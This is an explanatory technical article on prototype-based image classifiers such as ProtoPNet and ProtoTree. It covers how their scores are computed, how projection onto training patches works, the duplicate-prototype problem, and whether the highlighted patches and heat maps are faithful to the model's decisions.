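# Showing what a learned prototype represents: nearest training images, saliency maps and how faithful they are

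## How a prototype classifier reaches a decision and what it displays

A prototype classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into classes by comparing parts of each picture with stored examples, called prototypes. Given a photograph of a bird, the program computes how closely some part of it resembles each prototype, such as a woodpecker head or a sparrow wing. It then adds up the resemblances for each species and outputs the species with the highest total. A prototype is a vector (a list of numbers), so to explain its answer with pictures, the program displays a patch of a training photograph beside the patch of the new photograph that matched it. Researchers summarize this arrangement as "this looks like that". Since *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), they have argued over whether those patches show what the program used to reach its decision.

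The design dates from ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) described in *This Looks Like That* and presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They liken its procedure to that of a radiologist who compares a suspected tumour with prototypical tumour images. *This looks like what?*, a survey by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), found 53 papers on such models in leading venues up to 2025, 42 of them about images.

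### From a photograph to a total for each species

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps that turns this grid into smaller grids. At each step it slides small filters over the previous grid and computes a weighted sum of the numbers under each filter. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the network's answers on labelled photographs are mostly right.

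ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, called a latent patch, of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. If the image is divided evenly, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, although pixels outside that square can also affect the cell's vector.

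A prototype has the same length as a latent patch, so the program can measure the distance *d* between them: the square root of the summed squared differences, number by number. ProtoPNet then turns distance into similarity with the formula

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that, as *This Looks Like Those* (2023) explains, prevents numerical overflow. At *d* = 0 the similarity reaches its maximum, log(1/ε). As *d* grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the similarity sinks towards 0.

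The program makes this comparison at all 49 cells, and the results form the prototype's similarity map. The decision uses only the highest value in the map, called the similarity score, and not its position. A head prototype that best matched a branch in the corner would therefore add as much to the total as one that matched a head equally well.

Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes. For 200 bird species, that makes 2,000 prototypes and 98,000 comparisons per photograph, from which the network keeps 2,000 scores, one per prototype. A last layer multiplies each score by a weight and sums the products for each species. The weight starts at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. A final round of training pushes the weights between prototypes and other species towards 0, because the designers wanted few arguments like "this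 is a sparrow because it is not a woodpecker". The softmax function then converts the totals into probabilities.

Training uses only species labels, with no annotations showing where a head or a wing is. The training objective penalises wrong answers. It also encourages each image to have at least one latent patch close to a prototype of its own class, and to keep its latent patches far from the prototypes of other classes. Projection then replaces each learned prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its class. The photograph that supplied this patch is the prototype's source image.

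Most of the evidence on these models comes from two collections of photographs, CUB-200-2011 and Stanford Cars. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. Each photograph is labelled with a box round the bird, the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour. Some of the species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers, and Wah, Branson and colleagues reached only 10.3% accuracy on uncropped images with the methods of 2011. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large collection on which many networks, including ProtoPNet's, are first trained, so a network may already have seen some of the test images. Stanford Cars, according to TensorFlow's catalogue, contains 16,185 photographs of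 196 kinds of car, typically separated by make, model and year, and split almost equally between training and test sets.

Chen and colleagues follow one CUB test photograph, of a red-bellied woodpecker, through the whole calculation. Its head matches a stored head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matches a stored wing with 4.392. If ε is small enough to ignore, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125, so the logarithm compresses an eightfold difference in squared distance into two points of score. Chen and colleagues print three prototypes for the right species and three for a rival, the red-cockaded woodpecker:

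| Species | Prototype shown | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | another | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-cockaded | best of three | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | next | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | next | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

Including the prototypes not shown in the figure, the total is 32.736 for the red-bellied woodpecker and 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The red-bellied woodpecker has the highest total of any species, so the classifier identifies the bird correctly.

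Adding prototypes lowered accuracy on cropped CUB images by at most 3.5 percentage points, and raised it for two of the six networks tested. The resulting ProtoPNets scored between 76.1% and 80.2%. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%.

Later designers have changed the components more than the sequence of steps. Many replaced distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, including two of ProtoPNet's designers, reported in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need* (WACV 2026) that this switch improved accuracy in five prototype architectures. In a user study, people also judged the prototypes from cosine models more similar, by three to two. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) still describes the same sequence, in which the model finds the best match for each prototype in a grid of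 latent patches, computes a weighted sum for each class and chooses the class with the highest result.

### A tree in place of the sum

ProtoTree, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) introduced in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, keeps the grid and the best match but arranges the prototypes as a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype. Similarity is

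$$s = e^{-d}$$

which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with distance. (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, print this formula with *d* squared; the original has plain distance.) The tree treats the similarity as the probability of going right, and one minus the similarity as the probability of going left. A best match at distance 0.1, for instance, sends about 90% of the weight to the right.

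During training, a picture travels down every path at once. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the weight of the leaf at its end. Each leaf stores a distribution over the species, and the prediction is the weighted average of these distributions.

Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one species, and finding it in an image mostly raises that species' score. A ProtoTree prototype helps decide among many species, and its absence counts as much as its presence. In one example from Nauta and colleagues, the tree classifies a bird as a scarlet tanager because it has a red chest and a black wing and lacks a black stripe near the eye.

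After training, they found that the program can follow only the most probable path and still give the same answer as the full weighted average for 99.9% of CUB test images. Such a path passes at most nine prototypes. The whole pruned tree for CUB has about 202 prototypes and reaches 82.2% accuracy, against 79.2% for a ProtoPNet with 2,000. Some of that three-point gain probably comes from the ProtoTree's starting network, which was larger and already trained on photographs of plants and animals. The starting network is less likely to explain the reduction in prototypes. On Stanford Cars, the tree needed 195 prototypes where ProtoPNet had 1,960, at about equal accuracy.

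### What a reader of the display has to believe

For each prototype it shows, a ProtoPNet display sets out the new photograph with a box on it, the prototype as a patch cut from its source image, the source image itself, a heat map over the new photograph, and the numbers from the table above. The program makes the heat map by enlarging the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the picture, and draws the box round the pixels above a high percentile of that map. Duke Today's *This A.I. Birdwatcher Lets You ‘See’ Through the Eyes of a Machine* (2019) presented the result to the public in the spirit of its title. A reader who takes the display in that way accepts four claims:

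- This training patch is the prototype. The vector in the calculation is the one the network computes from the patch on display.
- This region is what matched. The pixels inside the box produced the similarity score, and those outside it hardly mattered.
- The match rests on something visible. Two patches that lie close together in latent space share a colour, a shape or a marking that a person could point to.
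- These prototypes settle the class. The rows on display are enough to account for the answer.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A box may be on the right part of the bird even though the network matched the photograph's texture there rather than the plumage. In the woodpecker example, the three visible rows supply 16.929 of the 32.736 points, a little over half, so a reader who sees only those rows cannot check the rest.

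The claim about visible likeness is the easiest to overlook, because Chen and colleagues build it into their account of the similarity score. A high score means that some latent patch lies very near the prototype, which they write "in turn means" that the image contains a patch with a similar concept. The model calculates the distance, but the second step assumes that training has placed patches with similar concepts close together in the latent space. They support this assumption with examples, such as a prototype whose nearest patches across the dataset are all heads of black-footed albatrosses. Nauta and colleagues were more guarded about their own tree, and reported that it was not always clear why the model rated an image as highly similar to a prototype.

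### Faithfulness, and the case for building the explanation in

A display can persuade people and still misrepresent the model. The standard treatment of this problem, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge who is weighing a prediction of reoffending.

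Asking people whether a highlighted patch looks right cannot measure faithfulness. People find a patch on a bird's head plausible because they identify birds by their heads, but the network may have used the sky.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. No one has since found a way to measure faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions and whose verdicts can vary between models and tasks.

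Designers of prototype models make the explanation part of the calculation. Rudin (2018), one of ProtoPNet's designers, gives the general argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation produced afterwards for an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and make the opaque model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which those are. Even an explanation that always matches the model's answers may reach them from different information. Rudin also objects that saliency maps, which give every pixel a value for its importance to the output, show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky"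 and "transverse flute", drawn on the same photograph of a dog, look essentially alike.

ProtoPNet avoids much of this because its explanations, in Chen and colleagues' words, "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". Removing the head prototype from the woodpecker's list lowers the total by exactly 7.669 points. A heat map drawn afterwards for an ordinary network doesn't guarantee that the pixels it marks have such an exact effect. Nauta and colleagues make the same argument for the tree, which routes images using the same latent patches whose sources it displays and is small enough to print in full.

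The designers' argument holds for the scores, the weights and the sum, but not for the boxes and heat maps, which the program draws from the similarity map for the reader and which play no part in the classification. The argument also cannot establish that a short distance in latent space corresponds to a visible likeness. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests to these models as to any other, because inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise". Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the patches of both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree and concluded that prototype models built on convolutional networks are not yet self-explanatory. Three years later, Moffett and colleagues still called the explanations faithful.

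## Replacing a prototype with its nearest training patch

A ProtoPNet can show a training patch as its prototype only because of projection. During most of training, a prototype is a vector that the training procedure adjusts to lower the objective, and there may be no photograph that the network would turn into that vector. Projection replaces it with the nearest vector that the network produces from a training patch.

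Chen and colleagues project each prototype separately. The program runs every training photograph of the prototype's class through the network and collects the latent patches. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species, so at 49 cells each a prototype has some 1,470 candidates. The program measures the distance from the prototype to every candidate and overwrites the prototype with the nearest one:

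$$\mathbf{p}_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{\mathbf{z}\in\mathcal{Z}_j}\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}_j$ is the set of all latent patches from training images of the prototype's class. The search takes about as much computation as passing those images through one more ordinary layer.

Overwriting the prototypes changes the class scores, so the program then refits the last layer, penalizing the weights that connect each prototype to classes other than its own. The prototypes and the rest of the network stay frozen, which makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

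The display also depends on freezing the convolutional layers after the last projection. If they kept learning, the source image would yield a slightly different latent patch, and the stored vector would no longer equal it. This mismatch is present for most of training. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which describes a prototype model for finding epileptic discharges in brain recordings, reports that the original ProtoPNet projected only at epochs 10, 20 and 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and that its prototypes moved freely in between.

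### How much projection can change a prediction

Chen and colleagues proved that projection cannot overturn a confident correct prediction, provided the prototypes move only a little. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns a photograph that the model classified correctly before projection. Write **b** for a prototype before projection, **a** for the same prototype afterwards, and **z** for the photograph's latent patch nearest to **b**. The theorem assumes that, for some number δ between 0 and 1:

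- **z** is still the photograph's nearest latent patch once the prototype has moved to **a**.
- For prototypes of the correct class, ‖**a** − **b**‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)‖**z** − **b**‖, and ‖**z** − **b**‖ ≤ √(1−δ).
- For prototypes of every other class, ‖**a** − **b**‖ ≤ θ‖**z** − **b**‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every class has the same number *m′* of prototypes, each with weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

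The correct class's total (its logit) can then fall by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and the total of any other class can rise by at most the same amount. If the top two classes are at least 2Δ<sub>max</sub> apart, the prediction stands.

With ten prototypes per class and δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by up to 22% of its distance to the photograph's nearest patch, and a prototype of another class by a little under 18%. The bound is 10 × log(2.25), or about 8.1, so the leading class needs a margin of twice that, 16.2 points. By comparison, the red-bellied woodpecker class in Chen and colleagues' worked example scored 15.85 points higher than the red-cockaded.

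As δ goes to 0, so does the permitted movement, but the bound only falls to 10 × log 2, about 6.9. A photograph with a margin of ten points therefore has no guarantee even if projection hardly moves the prototypes. The bound is looser than it needs to be. Similarity falls steadily with distance, and under the second assumption the distance from **z** to the prototype grows by a factor of at most √(1+δ), so one prototype's score can fall by at most log(1+δ). For ten prototypes, this limits the total fall to 4.05 points at δ = 0.5, and the limit goes to 0 as δ does. A similar calculation limits a rival's gain to 4.05 at δ = 0.5, so a margin of 8.1 would be enough.

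The assumptions are more restrictive than the size of the bound. The distance a prototype is allowed to move is proportional to its distance from the photograph's patch, so it can move least for the photographs that match it best. When the procedure first projects, the weights between prototypes and other classes are −0.5 instead of the assumed 0. Chen and colleagues expect the training objective to keep the movement small, but the relevant part only requires each training image to have some latent patch near *at least one* prototype of its class. One well-placed prototype can satisfy this while the other nine lie far from any patch.

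Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem's guarantee covers only the model's predictions, not what a prototype represents. Suppose a learned prototype lies at distance 0.30 from a patch of throat feathers and 0.31 from a patch of reeds. Projection replaces the prototype with the throat patch. The scores may barely change, but a reader now sees a throat where a slightly different training run would have shown reeds.

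### What the stored patch settles

After projection and refitting, the stored vector exactly equals the latent patch at a known cell of a known photograph. Anyone who has the model can check this by running that photograph through it. The distance between the prototype and the patch will be 0, so the prototype's similarity score will be at its maximum, log(1/ε).

The patch alone does not show which of its features the vector encodes. Even the nominal square of 32 × 32 pixels behind one cell holds 3,072 colour values, and the network reduces them, along with pixels from further out, to as few as 128 numbers. Many different arrangements of pixels must therefore produce the same or nearly the same vector. If the patch shows a red throat, for example, a reader cannot tell from it whether the vector encodes the throat's colour, outline, texture or some combination of these.

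A single patch also doesn't show what else would match the prototype. To find out, Chen and colleagues searched the whole dataset for each prototype's nearest patches. For one prototype these were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and for another the feet of a gull. Prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of classes usually showed background, and the program can prune them automatically. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same pruning step, because such prototypes contradict the aim of learning parts specific to a class. However, this rule can miss some background prototypes. If one species nearly always appears in front of the sea, a sea prototype's nearest patches will all come from that species, and the rule won't remove it.

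### When the stored vector is not a training patch

Some models skip projection and look up a training patch only for display. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, AMP (Adaptive Manifold Prototypes). Its prototypes are directions in latent space, and for each direction the program retrieves the training patch of the same class that responds to it most strongly. The model classifies images using the directions, not the retrieved patches.

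Without projection, the prototype vector used in the calculation differs from the latent vector of the training patch displayed for it. Suppose that in such a ProtoPNet the nearest training patch lies at distance 0.5 from the prototype, and a latent patch from a new photograph lies at distance 0.1. The new patch scores about 4.6, while the training patch would score about 1.6, so the training patch shown for the prototype matches it much less well than the new patch does. The two displayed patches are between 0.4 and 0.6 apart in latent space, and the model never compares them. The nearest training image shows roughly where the prototype lies in latent space, but readers cannot judge how roughly unless the display also gives the image's distance from the prototype.

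AMP chooses the patch with the highest response. The response is the square of a dot product, so it grows with the latent patch's length as well as its alignment with the prototype's direction. A vector of length 10 at 60° to that direction gives a response of 25, while a perfectly aligned vector of length 4 gives 16. Unless the network's vectors have similar lengths, the retrieved patch may point mostly in a different direction from the prototype.

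There is some evidence that the gap can be large. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, argue that ProtoPNet's training objective pushes the prototypes of different classes as far as possible from the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. They call these trivial prototypes and add a second kind, support prototypes, which an extra term in the objective pulls towards prototypes of other classes and so towards the boundary. The name "support" comes from the support vector machine, an older classifier that relies on the training examples nearest the boundary.

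In one of their networks, the average cosine distance between prototypes of different classes was 0.73 for support prototypes and 1.00 for trivial ones. For the latent patches nearest to those prototypes, the averages were 0.93 and 0.92. If projection replaces the prototypes with these patches, it removes nearly all of the difference between the two kinds that the extra terms created, at least on this measure.

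Combining the two kinds of prototype improves accuracy. On cropped CUB images, the same network reached 81.2% with trivial prototypes, 81.8% with support prototypes and 83.2% with both. Using two branches of the same kind was less accurate than combining the two kinds. Wang and colleagues also show examples from two albatross species in which trivial prototypes fell on the sea and support prototypes fell on the bird. The difference was smaller when averaged over the uncropped test set, where the share of the heat maps that fell on the bird was 63.1% for trivial prototypes and 63.9% for support prototypes, although other measures of overlap favoured support prototypes more clearly.

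### Several patches, a decoder or a generated image

A single patch leaves the reader guessing which of its features count, and showing several patches for one prototype narrows the guess. *This Looks Like Those* does this by turning the prototype from a point into a ball. With *d* for the distance to the ball's centre and *r* for its radius setting, the similarity becomes

$$s = \min\left(\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right)$$

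so the score stops rising once *d*² drops below *r*. Every training patch inside that limit gets the same score, and the program may show any of them as the prototype. The model needs no projection, and it has no gap either, because for the purposes of the score each displayed patch is as good as the centre.

The extra patches can correct a natural misreading. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet displayed a patch with a red throat, the feature a birdwatcher would use. Some patches inside the corresponding ball had red throats and others had grey ones, but all showed a grey head and the transition from head to body. The red may therefore have mattered less than it seemed from the single patch.

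A ball can also contain no training patches. In one bird model with 202 prototypes, only 61 balls contained any at a starting radius of 4.0. Removing the empty balls and refitting the last layer reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%, so the removed prototypes had evidently contributed to accuracy even though no training patch lay close to them. At a radius of 4.5, the model kept 188 balls and lost no accuracy. Larger balls include patches that have less in common, so the designers had to tune the radius.

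They also tested the display on people recruited online, about 50 for each model. Each participant saw the evidence for a model's two leading classes and had to pick the one the model had predicted. Those who saw several patches per prototype were right 62.1% of the time. Those who saw ProtoPNet's single patches were right 51.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) start from a related complaint, that one prototype can refer to different things in the real world. Their network stores no prototype vectors to project. As Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) explain in *ProtoMask*, PIP-Net skips the comparison and uses each channel of the final grid (the same position in every cell's vector) directly as a prototype's similarity map. A display can therefore only show training patches on which a channel responds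 strongly, and the reader has to infer what they have in common.

ProtoPNet's closest predecessor, described in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), generates a picture of each prototype instead of finding a training image to represent it. It trains an encoder, which turns a whole image into a short vector, together with a decoder, which turns such a vector back into an image. The decoder produces the pictures from the prototypes. Two terms in the training objective keep these pictures realistic. The first pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training image, and the second pulls every encoded training image towards at least one prototype. When Li and colleagues removed the first term, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they removed the second, some prototypes came out similar to each other and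 the set no longer covered the data. ProtoPNet has a counterpart to the second term in its objective and uses projection in place of the first.

A decoder can reveal something that a training patch hides. One of Li and colleagues' models classified pictures of cars by viewing angle, and all its decoded prototypes had the same average colour, because colour does not help to determine the angle. A retrieved photograph would have shown a car of a particular colour, and a reader might have thought that the colour mattered. But a poor decoder also loses detail. On pictures of clothing, the decoded prototypes lacked stripes and collars. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had recognised outline as the important feature, but the decoder may have failed to reproduce the details. Chen and colleagues dropped the decoder because, they report, it does not produce realistic prototypes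 for natural photographs.

Image generators have since become much better, and *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses one to revive the idea. It conditions a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step, on the whole final grid of an image classifier. The goal is a natural-looking image that the classifier would turn into the same grid, even if its pixels differ from the original's. Different random starts give different images. In principle, whatever stays constant across them is what the grid encodes.

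Neukirch and colleagues also measured how well this works by feeding 10,000 generated images back through the classifier. For ResNet-50, a common starting network for prototype models, the median cosine similarity between original and regenerated latent patches was only 0.40, and the top prediction agreed for 63% of images. For the newer ConvNeXt, the figures were 0.61 and 76%. The ResNet-50 images often kept the content and layout but changed colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to the network's features, not to the generator.

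Neukirch and colleagues tested whole grids, not prototypes. A prototype is the vector of a single cell, so the generator would need the other 48 to produce an image, and the result would depend on how someone chose them. The generator also fills in plausible detail from its own training. Each classifier needs its own generator, which took 45 to 60 hours to train on two graphics processors. Meinert and colleagues add that a cell in a deep network can depend on the entire image, a problem that a sharper picture does not solve.

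### Duplicate prototypes

Two learned prototypes that lie close together may have the same nearest training patch. Projection then makes them identical, so they get the same score on every photograph and the class total counts the same evidence twice.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) counted identical and similar prototypes in a ProtoPNet trained on CUB, with ten prototypes per species and therefore 9,000 same-species pairs. It found 63 pairs of identical prototypes, and 93 pairs close enough in latent space to count as visually similar. Those 93 pairs are about 1% of all the pairs, but they involve 164 prototypes, or 8% of the total. *ProtoX* (2022), which explains a trained software agent's behaviour by comparing its situations with stored ones, also reports significant repetition after projection. It merges identical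 prototypes and adjusts the last layer to make up for the missing copies. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) suggests that fixing the number of prototypes per class may cause the redundancy, and found less of it in ProtoTree, which learns about a tenth as many prototypes.

Later measurements look far worse. Meinert and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet on birds, dogs and cars and found that the average cosine distance between prototypes of the same class rounded to 0.00 on all three. But prototypes of different classes were only 0.01 to 0.03 apart, and the bird model still identified 68.6% of test images among 200 species, so small differences in direction must have carried a good deal of information. ProtoPNet also compares vectors by distance and keeps all their entries positive, which makes small angles likely. The result is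 therefore stronger evidence that the prototypes are crowded together than that they are copies of each other. Meinert and colleagues do infer a large number of duplicates in their own model, which compares whole segmented regions. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, likewise describe repetitive and redundant concepts as the usual outcome in this family of models.

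Jia and colleagues attribute duplicate prototypes to neural collapse, in which training to separate classes pulls the features of each class towards their average late in training. If all the latent patches of a species end up at one point, ten prototypes that follow them end up there too. This explanation is persuasive for full collapse, but real models stop well short of it. At full collapse, a head and a wing would have the same vector and no part prototype could exist, whereas the 2020 count found that most pairs were distinct.

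The usual way to keep prototypes of one class from coinciding is to penalize their similarity, as Wang and colleagues also do. Training can still make them similar if doing so improves classification enough. AMP instead requires the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular vectors of length 1, so no two can coincide. It enforces this by restricting training to the set of all such arrangements, called a Stiefel manifold. Each prototype also has a weight that can shrink to exactly zero, which switches the prototype off. Each class starts with ten prototypes, and most bird photographs activate three of them.

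With a ResNet-50, AMP reached 88.4% accuracy on CUB, compared with 85.2% without the constraint. Removing the constraint also lowered a score for how consistently a prototype falls on the same body part, from 76.8 to 65.0. Neither figure measures duplication, but 50 people who compared the displays rated AMP's parts as more distinct than ProtoPNet's. The constraint rules out duplicate prototypes, but projecting them onto real latent patches would violate it, because those patches are not perpendicular to one another. AMP therefore only retrieves patches for display, and these do not exactly equal the prototypes, as they would after projection.

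Perpendicular prototypes can still respond to the same place. *OPAL* (2026) introduces a score for this overlap. It is 0 when all of a class's prototypes peak in different grid cells and 1 when they all peak in the same cell. The paper's tests support combining perpendicular prototypes with a mechanism that makes them compete for locations.

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), the user repairs the model by deleting unwanted prototypes, and the program looks for a last layer that doesn't use them. The researchers wanted to delete ten of the 21 prototypes in a skin-cancer model but could not remove one of the ten without losing accuracy. They then drew 25 more candidates from the training images, rejected nine as background or duplicates, and deleted all ten unwanted prototypes. The resulting model, with 27 prototypes, was as accurate as the original.

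## Turning the similarity map into a highlighted patch

After projection, the program knows which cell of which training photograph each prototype came from. But a cell is a position in a 7 × 7 grid, and a reader needs to see pixels. Chen and colleagues get from the grid to the pixels with an upsampling display (steps 1 and 2 below) and a percentile crop (steps 3 and 4). For one prototype and one photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the program goes through these steps:

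1. Run the photograph through the network and compute the prototype's similarity to each of the 49 latent patches.
2. Enlarge the resulting 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 by cubic interpolation, which fills in the values between cells along smooth curves.
3. Find the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, meaning the value that 95% of its pixels fall below, and keep every pixel at or above it.
4. Draw the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the kept pixels.

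The program does this twice for each row of an explanation, once to cut the prototype's patch out of the source image and once to draw the box on the new photograph. Several later models, including ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet, inherited the procedure along with ProtoPNet's code, according to *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023).

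The same steps can produce differently shaped maps on the source image and a new photograph. On the source image, the prototype's own cell has the maximum similarity, about 9.2 if ε is 0.0001, while a neighbouring cell at distance 0.5 gets only 1.6, so the map has one steep peak. On a new photograph, the best match is weaker and other cells can have nearly the same similarity, so the rectangle may be much larger.

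### The designers' reason for the rule

Chen and colleagues reason that the patch corresponding to a prototype should be the one on which the prototype "activates most strongly". This explains why they keep the highest values, but not why they keep 5% of the pixels rather than 2% or 10%, or why a position in the grid should correspond to the same relative position in the photograph.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, complain that the original paper gives no justification for the procedure. They think its designers relied on the latent patches keeping the layout of the image, and point out that transposing the grid would destroy that correspondence. If a network swapped the rows and columns of its final grid before comparing it with the prototypes, each prototype would have the same best match with the same score, so every prediction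 would stay the same. But the enlarged map would be flipped across its diagonal, so a head in the upper right of the photograph would produce a rectangle in the lower left.

Ordinary convolutional networks do not do this, because their sliding filters keep the results for neighbouring pixels next to each other. But the example shows that the display relies on an assumption about layout that classification does not need. How well the assumption holds depends partly on each cell's receptive field. Xu-Darme and colleagues noticed that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but never uses it.

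### ProtoTree keeps only the best cell

For ProtoTree, Nauta and colleagues also enlarge the similarity map by cubic interpolation, but place the rectangle at the location of the nearest latent patch. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, the program does this by setting every cell except the one with the highest similarity to 0 before it enlarges the map.

The enlarged map then contains a single bump. Its shape is the same for every prototype and photograph, so the rectangle is always about the same size unless the bump runs into the edge of the photograph. With a cut at the 95th percentile, the rectangle would be about 54 pixels across, though Nauta and colleagues give no percentile.

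This display reflects the decision more closely than ProtoPNet's, since both models use only the best cell's value. However, readers can no longer see whether another part of the photograph matched almost as well.

### What a percentile cut keeps and discards

A percentile cut works by rank, so it fixes the number of surviving pixels before the program has looked at the photograph. The image has 50,176 pixels, and one grid cell covers 1,024 of them:

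| Cut | Share kept | Pixels kept | Equivalent in grid cells | Side of a square of that area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 10% | about 5,018 | 4.9 | 71 pixels |
| 95th percentile | 5% | about 2,509 | 2.5 | 50 pixels |
| 98th percentile | 2% | about 1,004 | 1.0 | 32 pixels |

A small invented map shows the consequences. The example skips the enlargement so that readers can check it by hand. It applies the 95th-percentile cut directly to the 49 cells and keeps the three highest.

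| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **2** | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **3** | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **4** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **5** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **6** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **7** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

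The cutoff keeps the cells with values 6.0, 5.0 and 4.8, and the rectangle around them covers 2 × 2 cells, or 64 × 64 pixels.

Dividing every number by ten lowers the best match from 6.0 to 0.6, which in ProtoPNet's formula corresponds to a rise in distance from about 0.05 to about 1.1. The same three cells remain, so the rectangle does not change. This is also true if the map is enlarged first, because interpolation computes weighted sums of the cells, and those sums are divided by ten too. The crop therefore does not show how strong a match is. A photograph of an empty beach would normally get a rectangle for every woodpecker prototype, and only the score printed beside it would show that nothing matched.

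The second effect appears if we raise the cell in row 6, column 6 of the original map from 1.0 to 4.9. The three highest cells are now 6.0, 5.0 and 4.9, and the smallest rectangle that contains them spans rows 2 to 6 and columns 2 to 6. It covers 25 cells, or 51% of the photograph, although 22 of those cells are below the cut. The display has grown from a small patch to half the picture, but the similarity score is still 6.0, so the decision is the same. If the program enlarged the map first, both peaks would still be above the cut.

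This happens because of how the code crops the patch. The routine in *helpers.py*, from the GitHub repository of a later prototype model called ProtoVAE, finds the first and last rows and columns that contain any surviving pixel. It does not check whether those pixels are connected, so a single one in a far corner can stretch the rectangle. The routine also removes only values strictly below the threshold, so if a map were completely flat, every pixel would equal the threshold and the "patch" would be the whole photograph. Carmichael and colleagues warn of a more common case, in which several top values are nearly equal and the box ends up on wildly inaccurate parts of the image.

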